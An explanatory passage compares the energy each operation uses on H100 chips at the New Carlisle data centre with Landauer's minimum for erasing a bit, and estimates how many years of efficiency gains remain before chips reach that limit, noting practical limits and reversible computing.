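New Carlisle has 1.1 GW of capacity for the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips, or about 1,600 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation takes at least 1.6 × 10⁻¹² joules. That is about 550 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

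The real gap is smaller because an ordinary circuit erases many bits when it multiplies two numbers. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, chips could become about 550,000 times as energy-efficient before they reached the limit, which would take about 39 years at the recent rate of 40% a year. If each operation erases 100 bits, they could become 5.5 million times as efficient, which would take about 46 years.

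Chips will almost certainly reach practical limits much earlier. Landauer's minimum assumes the circuit works extremely slowly, while a useful chip must switch billions of times a second. Its signals must also be much stronger than thermal noise, or bits would flip by accident. Landauer's formula leaves out the energy lost in moving data between memory and processor, a loss that Dettmers emphasises.

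The limit is also not absolute, because it applies only to erasing information, not to all computation. In principle, a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could use less energy per operation than the limit allows. Nobody has built one that can compete with ordinary chips, so engineers will probably run out of ways to improve transistors and wires before they reach the limit.
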